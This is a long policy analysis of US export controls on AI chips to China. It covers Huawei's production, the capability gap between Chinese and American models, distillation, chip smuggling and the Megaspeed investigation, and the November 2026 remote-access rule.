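More chips also mean more breakdowns. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Matching 16,384 B300s would take about 110,000 Ascend 950s. If each Ascend failed as often as Meta's chips did, an interruption would come about every 27 minutes. The extra switches and optical links can fail too. Engineers can save their progress often and keep spare chips ready, but that takes time and hardware.

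Huawei has already scaled back its plans for the system after that. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reported that Huawei said in September 2026 that the Ascend 960 version would join 4,096 chips instead of 15,488. The Taiwanese outlet cited experts who attributed the cut to shortages of production capacity and HBM.

### Would imported chips add to China's compute?

Dwarkesh Patel argued that the point about energy counts against Huang, because if China has powered data centres standing empty, more American chips would give it more compute. Huang assumes that if America doesn't sell, Huawei will fill the gap, which it can do only if it has chips to spare.

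Huawei says it sells every Ascend AI chip it can make, gives priority to customers in China and exports only small amounts. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, told journalists in September that Ascend's share of the Chinese market had passed Nvidia's in the data Huawei could count, but that supply was now the problem, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). A senior vice-president of Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese chip designer, also described computing power as "in short supply" in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

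These remarks need some caution, because companies like to say that their products are selling out. But telling foreign customers that they will have to wait is a poor way to win them, and the memory figures also suggest a shortage. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese chip designers to reach that share. With Nvidia's sales shut out, they could do so even while Chinese companies have far fewer chips than they want.

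While the shortage lasts, imported chips would mostly add to China's compute, because Huawei would still sell everything it made, though perhaps at lower prices. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Each H200 also has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 3 million would contain about twice as much HBM as China's whole stockpile.

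The Institute for Progress made a similar calculation for the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. With B30A sales, it would obtain less than four times as much. Like McGuire's, this result depends on how many chips the analysts assume Nvidia would sell.

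Huang's argument about replacement could become true later. Imported chips would lower prices, leaving Huawei less money to develop its next chips, and once Huawei can make as many as its customers want, each import would also take a sale from it. Xu expects supply and demand for AI chips to balance worldwide in about 2029, and later in China. Until then, keeping Nvidia out leaves Chinese developers with less compute, and Huawei gains mostly through higher prices and customers who get used to its software.

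### The outlook for 2027 and 2028

Huawei's output is growing, but Nvidia's is growing faster. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though it doubles the number of chips it makes each year. In his median case, the figure falls to 1% by 2027.

McGuire assumed that Huawei would still be making the Ascend 950 in 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. Huawei plans for each generation to be about twice as fast as the last. If all 4 million chips in McGuire's high case were 960s, Huawei would reach about 4% of Nvidia's output instead of 2%.

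Memory should become less of a problem by 2028. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's figures, expects ChangXin to raise the capacity it gives to HBM from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips will also do more with each gigabyte. They pair it with 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two gives the whole gap:

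- 2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200;
- 2028: 11 × 9 = about 100.

By that measure, Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026, as well as smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese makers, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

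China's chances improve after that. In an optimistic case for 2030 that assumes far more Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. Nvidia would still be well ahead, but Huawei alone would be making at least half as much computing power as Nvidia makes in 2026. For anyone worried about China reaching a fixed level of capability, that total matters more than Huawei's share.

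Chinese toolmakers could also do better than these forecasts assume. American Affairs (2026) argues that they are already ascendant and will dramatically affect the world's IT industry by the end of the decade. Huawei hopes to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. The controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Huawei has begun with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own processors in 2028, using circuits that TSMC can print about twice as densely.

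## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and US officials expected a shortage of chips to hold Chinese AI back. It is hard to tell how much it has, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips after 2022. American developers might have led even then, since they had more money and an earlier start with large language models.

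The controls also took effect slowly and with gaps. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and the chips it sold still work. Meanwhile, Beijing pushed companies towards Chinese hardware, Chinese engineers found cheaper ways to train models, and some developers copied American ones. A chip shortage may leave a country with weaker models, or with good models but too few chips to run them for everyone who wants them. It may also help the country's own chipmakers by removing a foreign competitor.

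### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. Chip controls don't directly cause either inefficiency, but they make the extra compute more expensive.

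In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. He said that American companies put huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute.

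Huang similarly told Patel that Chinese researchers invent very clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute". Smith points out that this undercuts Huang's claim that China already has all the compute it needs.

Chinese executives may have reasons to exaggerate their chip shortage, since they can use it to excuse weak models and argue for state support. But some companies have turned away business. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its developer service in February 2025 because it was short of servers, and Zhipu restricted new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026. Rationing alone doesn't show that the controls are responsible, because American companies have also limited their heaviest users during a worldwide shortage. The delay to DeepSeek's V4 is also ambiguous, since both the American controls and encouragement from the Chinese government gave the company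 reason to adapt the model to Chinese chips.

### The gap in months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tests models for the US Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. To compare models, it borrows a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability)).

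CAISI estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. With these estimates, CAISI can look up when American models reached the capability of a given Chinese one.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Since 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

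DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can tune their models for public tests or accidentally train them on the answers. CAISI has an interest in finding an American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

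*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in 17 sets of tests. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

The gap seems smallest when analysts express it as a percentage. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages are a poor guide to how far behind China is in time, because on tests that nearly every good model passes, a lead of a few percent can represent many months of work.

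The estimated gap between Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July, and the best American models depends heavily on the measure. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead, and it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated a gap of about one and a half months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, more than half of which consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well. On Epoch AI's index, which estimates the difficulty of each test much as CAISI does, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It did worse on hard mathematics than a seven-month-old model from OpenAI.

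K3 was also weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web programs. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and K3 in none.

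Two weeks before the K3 results came out, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Tester | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | June | CAISI | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | July | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
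| Kimi K3 | July | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | AISI | 4 months |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The figures for 2026 suggest that the gap is now somewhat smaller than this average. But the data start after the first controls of October 2022, so they don't show how large the gap was before them.

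All these figures measure the age of the American model that a new Chinese model matches. They leave out models that American companies have built but not released. scaling01 therefore also estimated that Moonshot and Zhipu would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, nearly nine months after its announcement in April. Moonshot seems to have been faster, since in October AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to a later Anthropic model, though AISI's tests differ from Epoch AI's.

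The gap between the best Chinese and American models may be about to grow again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao three days later that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive.

### A smaller gap than the chip shortage predicts

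Amodei guesses that better methods cut training costs to a quarter each year, which gives a rough way to estimate how far behind a shortage of chips should put China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It estimates that strict enforcement would raise this ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. At Amodei's rate, a sixfold disadvantage should put China about 15 months behind. The measured gap of four to eight months would correspond to a US advantage in compute of only 1.6 to 2.5 times.

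One possible reason is that Amodei's guess is too low. If better methods cut costs to a tenth each year, a sixfold disadvantage would delay Chinese developers by only nine months. National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute one developer can use for one model. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and several of them duplicate each other's research. A Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on one large training run and skip some experiments by reading what others have published.

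The calculation is too rough to show how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. It suggests that compute is only one cause of the gap, and that something has helped Chinese developers make up for having less of it. The main candidates are more efficient methods and copying.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek became the best-known evidence against the controls because of the computing cost of $5.576 million in its December 2024 technical report on V3. The company had used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months, or 2.788 million chip-hours, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

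The figure covers the final training of one model and, as DeepSeek's report states, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, and because it uses a rental price for the chips, it doesn't show what the company paid for its hardware. Buying the chips at around $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million. The figure was accurate as DeepSeek defined it, but many readers took it for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI.

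V3 shows how engineers can work around a restriction, in this case the H800's slow links to other chips. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and overlapped calculation with communication. The method worked well, but the reserved cores could not do arithmetic for the model. Engineers with H100s might have reserved some cores too, though faster links would have given them less reason to.

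Chinese developers have also made models cheaper to run. In the standard design, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp first scans the earlier tokens using less computation, then makes the full comparison with only 2,048 of them, about 2% of a 100,000-token text. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, said Chinese labs found such methods because they could not simply use more chips, as American labs did at first (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

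Burke is probably right that scarcity directed Chinese research towards efficiency, but it is less clear that this helped China gain on the United States. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American company can apply them on far more chips. American companies keep most of their methods secret, so some may have found similar savings. When CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. That is a useful advantage, but much smaller than the $5.6 million figure suggested.

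China's strong open models are weak evidence against the controls. They show that Chinese developers can build good models with the chips they have, which both sides now accept, but not what those developers would have built with five times as many.

### Copying the leaders

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is small, even if Chinese labs are not unusually efficient. It takes far less compute than developing the same abilities independently.

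DeepSeek showed how well distillation works in its January 2025 paper on R1. Its researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, produced with R1. The model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A second copy of the Qwen model, trained by trial and error, solved 47%. The researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more compute.

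In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. That is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, which suggests that copying Claude contributed little to DeepSeek's success. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions.

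The US government made the accusation officially on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The security news site CyberScoop quoted the agencies as writing that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also alleged that copying had allowed DeepSeek to understate its training costs.

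China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, Osmonbekov reported. In November, two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, while an unnamed American official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed.

The scale of the copying fits the more moderate view. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from American models would be a tiny part of such a model's training data. They could still matter a lot in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, because developers need far fewer examples there. Distillation can therefore explain why Chinese models catch up quickly on popular tasks, but not the engineering that lets DeepSeek train and run large models cheaply.

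Distillation also limits how close a rival can get, since the stronger model has to exist first. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that copied abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. His prediction will be hard to test because Washington restricted remote access to chips in November, while American companies were also trying to stop distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either measure could be the cause.

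Copying may also have hidden some of the controls' effect. A developer short of chips has more reason to copy, and copying can keep its models close to the American ones even if its own research has slowed. If the agencies are right about the scale of distillation, the small gap is better evidence of how badly American companies protect their models than of how well the chip controls work.

The controls have probably slowed the improvement of China's best models, but by months rather than years. The delay could be longer than the current gap between Chinese and American models only if China would have overtaken the United States by now without the controls, and there is little evidence for that. The delay is probably shorter than the gap, because American companies' greater wealth and experience explain part of the gap.

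### How many people can use the models?

A shortage of chips should more clearly limit how many copies of a model a country can run. Estimates of each country's compute depend on what analysts count. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, attributes 96% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but it counts chips by designer, so its figure includes Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts 74% of the world's compute in the United States. Rhodium Group's sixfold ratio is the most relevant figure, because it covers the chips that Chinese firms can use, wherever those chips are.

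Cheaper models make up for part of the shortage. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Using a fifth of the compute would nearly offset a sixfold shortage for those tasks, but price is an imperfect measure of compute because it also includes profit margins. American companies also sell small, cheap models. Kanitkar says the best American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks, which tend to use the most compute.

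Tao reports an official estimate that over 700 million people in China had tried generative AI by mid-2026, so the shortage has not kept ordinary people from trying chatbots. The shortage matters more for agents that work on a task for hours, since one such job can use as much compute as thousands of short questions.

Chinese developers can also reach users abroad without owning more chips. When they publish a model's weights, foreign organizations can run it on chips they own or rent, as CAISI did when it tested V4 on Nvidia chips in the cloud. This spreads Chinese models widely but doesn't help a Chinese company, or the Chinese government, that needs to run a million agents itself. The controls have probably limited China's ability to run AI at that scale considerably more than they have limited the quality of its best models.

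### Have the controls helped China's chip industry?

The best evidence for the view that the controls backfired comes from the chip industry. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the controls convinced Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency had become necessary, and says that Huawei's executives have openly acknowledged American policy's role. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025, although overall investment in chips dipped slightly.

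FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours strict controls, replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. According to The Cipher Brief, the Chinese government has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030. That programme started eight years before the first countrywide export control, which supports FDD's claim.

*The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, compared unilateral American measures with monthly export data. It found that American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, by the investment writer Klement (2026), puts the fall in American chip exports to China at 22%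 to 36%. Klement concludes that the controls failed to slow China and only moved American profits to other countries.

The trade data support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Klement notes that China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023, but most Chinese chips are older kinds that the controls largely don't restrict. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China now has about half the world's capacity to make these older chips. Extra imports of foreign machines also helped Chinese factories expand but left less business for Chinese toolmakers. Factories may have stockpiled some of these machines because they expected the allies to adopt their own controls.

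*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a study that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Some clearly have, including Naura and Huawei, but Huawei can't buy foreign HBM and SMIC can't buy EUV machines. Gains at some companies don't show that the industry as a whole makes more advanced chips than it would have without the controls.

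The effect depends on which product the United States withholds. Controls on finished AI chips send customers and money to Chinese chipmakers, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit what those chipmakers can produce. So far the limits on production have probably mattered more, because Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. That could change as Chinese companies use money from their new customers to learn to make the memory and machines themselves.

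In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report published in September 2026, Charles Wessner argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He recommends limited restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation. Amodei also doesn't expect the controls to hold China back for more than a few years, and he could accept most of Wessner's position.

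## How many restricted chips reach China anyway?

Chinese developers also use restricted American chips. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. The Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, so leaks may have given China more computing power than a year of Huawei's production. But most of the evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure is private, and the public evidence supports a smaller number.

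### Diversion and remote access

Diversion, the illegal transfer of restricted chips, usually begins with a legal sale. A company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and the seller checks the buyer and ships the servers. The buyer, or a firm further down the chain, then sends them on to China. Nvidia often never deals with the final owner, because it sells chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell finished machines to distributors and data-centre operators.

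With remote access, the chips stay abroad. A Chinese developer rents them from a local owner, and its engineers log in from China. If the training data is too bulky to send over a network, the engineers can carry it on hard drives. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Under BIS's old advice on remote access, such deals were generally legal if the owner of the servers was not a Chinese company.

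Rented chips are easier to cut off later than diverted ones, because a government can pressure the data centre, while a diverted chip will keep working in China until it wears out.

### From court cases to gigawatts

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the think tank had to rely on press reports and other scattered evidence. The Financial Times, drawing on sales contracts and company filings, reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

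Prosecutors have firmer evidence for smaller amounts, though nobody knows what share of the diversion gets caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers, and alleged that the group set out dummy machines for inspectors to count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

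Nanos and colleagues estimate the total differently. They compare the number of chips that leave the supply chain with the number they can find in data centres outside China. The difference includes smuggled chips, but also chips in any data centres they have missed and any chips still in warehouses. Some legal buyers do have idle chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in for lack of power. SemiAnalysis publishes some supporting evidence from customs records but sells the detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily tell how large these errors are.

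### Why Taiwan's and China's figures disagree

The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues give an innocent explanation for part of this gap. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. If a Taiwanese factory sells a $400,000 server to a buyer in Malaysia who resells it in China, Taiwan records a $400,000 export to Malaysia and nothing to China, while China records a $400,000 import from Taiwan.

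The gap shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January, but these differences explain little of the gap. Ordinary web servers, which the chip controls don't cover, would produce the same kind of gap if they took the same route. The ratio looks enormous partly because the Taiwanese figure is so small.

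Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculated an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per server in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade. Ordinary servers typically cost a small fraction of that, and they pull the average down because they share a customs code with the expensive ones. The average rose sharply in 2026 and passed that of servers going to the United States. Malaysia has a large data-centre industry, so expensive servers arriving there may stay. The evidence connecting the trade to China comes from the Chinese import records.

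Licensed sales could explain some of the Chinese imports. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in one quarter of 2026. But Nvidia had no obvious reason to send licensed chips through Malaysia or Indonesia.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026 in public records. At $400,000 per server, that would be about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips in total, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts.

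| Estimate | Period | Amount | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Press reports and other scattered evidence |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | Contracts and company filings |
| Nanos and colleagues, public data | 2026 | At least $11 billion, or about 220,000 chips | Customs records and average prices |
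| Nanos and colleagues, total | Cumulative | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or up to about 1.2 million chips | Largely private supply-chain data |

The public records for 2026 thus support about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. Earlier years would add some, and Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. A total in the hundreds of thousands of chips seems well supported. More than a million is possible, but accepting that figure requires trusting SemiAnalysis's private sources.

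### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore and a partner of Nvidia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments, unusually, described an open investigation into it, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

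No authority has publicly found that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. However, they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful.

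The case reached Nvidia's leadership because Jensen Huang, the chief executive, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. The concern for export compliance is that he had a personal tie to a customer that American officials were investigating. Some officials also suspect that she had links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it, and Reuters could not verify the reports. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Five days later Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and its chair said there were no plans to bring him back. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

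Hours later, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS will presume that it should deny licences to supply them. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but it does not say that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

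BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has challenged the department's handling of the case (EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026)). Officials may have wanted stronger evidence first, or feared that a public listing would disrupt the criminal investigation. But BIS needs only a risk to list a company, and it already had the power to do so in 2025. Before the listing, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not bind other potential suppliers.

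### From "no evidence" to the Senate hearing

In Taipei in May 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons, so nobody was going to put one in a backpack, and that customers monitored themselves carefully. But a system's weight does little to prevent diversion, since smugglers can use the same cargo planes and lorries as legal buyers.

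Huang's statement was wrong when he made it, because there was already some evidence to investigate. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in the same month that Huang spoke. The request doesn't prove diversion, and Huang may not have known about it.

Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling its chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the export controls. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which had blocked some attempts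 to inspect shipments, but was still looking.

In a carefully worded written statement, Huang told the committee he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". American export rules set a stricter standard. A seller counts as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. Investigators will therefore want to know what warning signs Nvidia's staff saw and how they responded.

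According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China. The committee has made no such finding. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Huang now argues that no company can stop smuggling alone. He has a point, because a chipmaker cannot search a warehouse in Johor or make a distributor open its accounts. But Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer that won't allow inspections.

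Senators also blame the government. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, wants the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to answer for his department's enforcement. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### What the November rule requires

The Commerce Department had long been working on a remote access rule, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that issuing it could help the department answer its critics. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November, the week Donald Trump was due to visit China, while the administration was divided over chip sales (Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026)). Unusually, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American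 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
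- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers of the data centre are. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

BIS will review applications for the data centres case by case. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies on this scale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. One that takes on Chinese customers later will need a licence too, so an operator can't import the chips for a local bank and then rent them to a developer in Shanghai. According to the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

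A volume is significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by a law firm. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s.

For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the figure is about 330 chips. That is enough for a small company or university group, but far too few to train a leading model.

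The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It could not easily train one large model across those sites, but it could run thousands of copies of a finished model, since each copy works independently. The rule is likely to restrict training models more than running them, unless BIS treats splitting rentals this way as evasion.

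The exemption for commercial recommender systems is another possible gap. These systems choose what to show users of online shops and social media, and BIS considers them a lesser threat, but they can run on the same chips that train language models. An operator would have to monitor what a Chinese tenant does with the chips, and BIS would have to trust the operator's account or check it.

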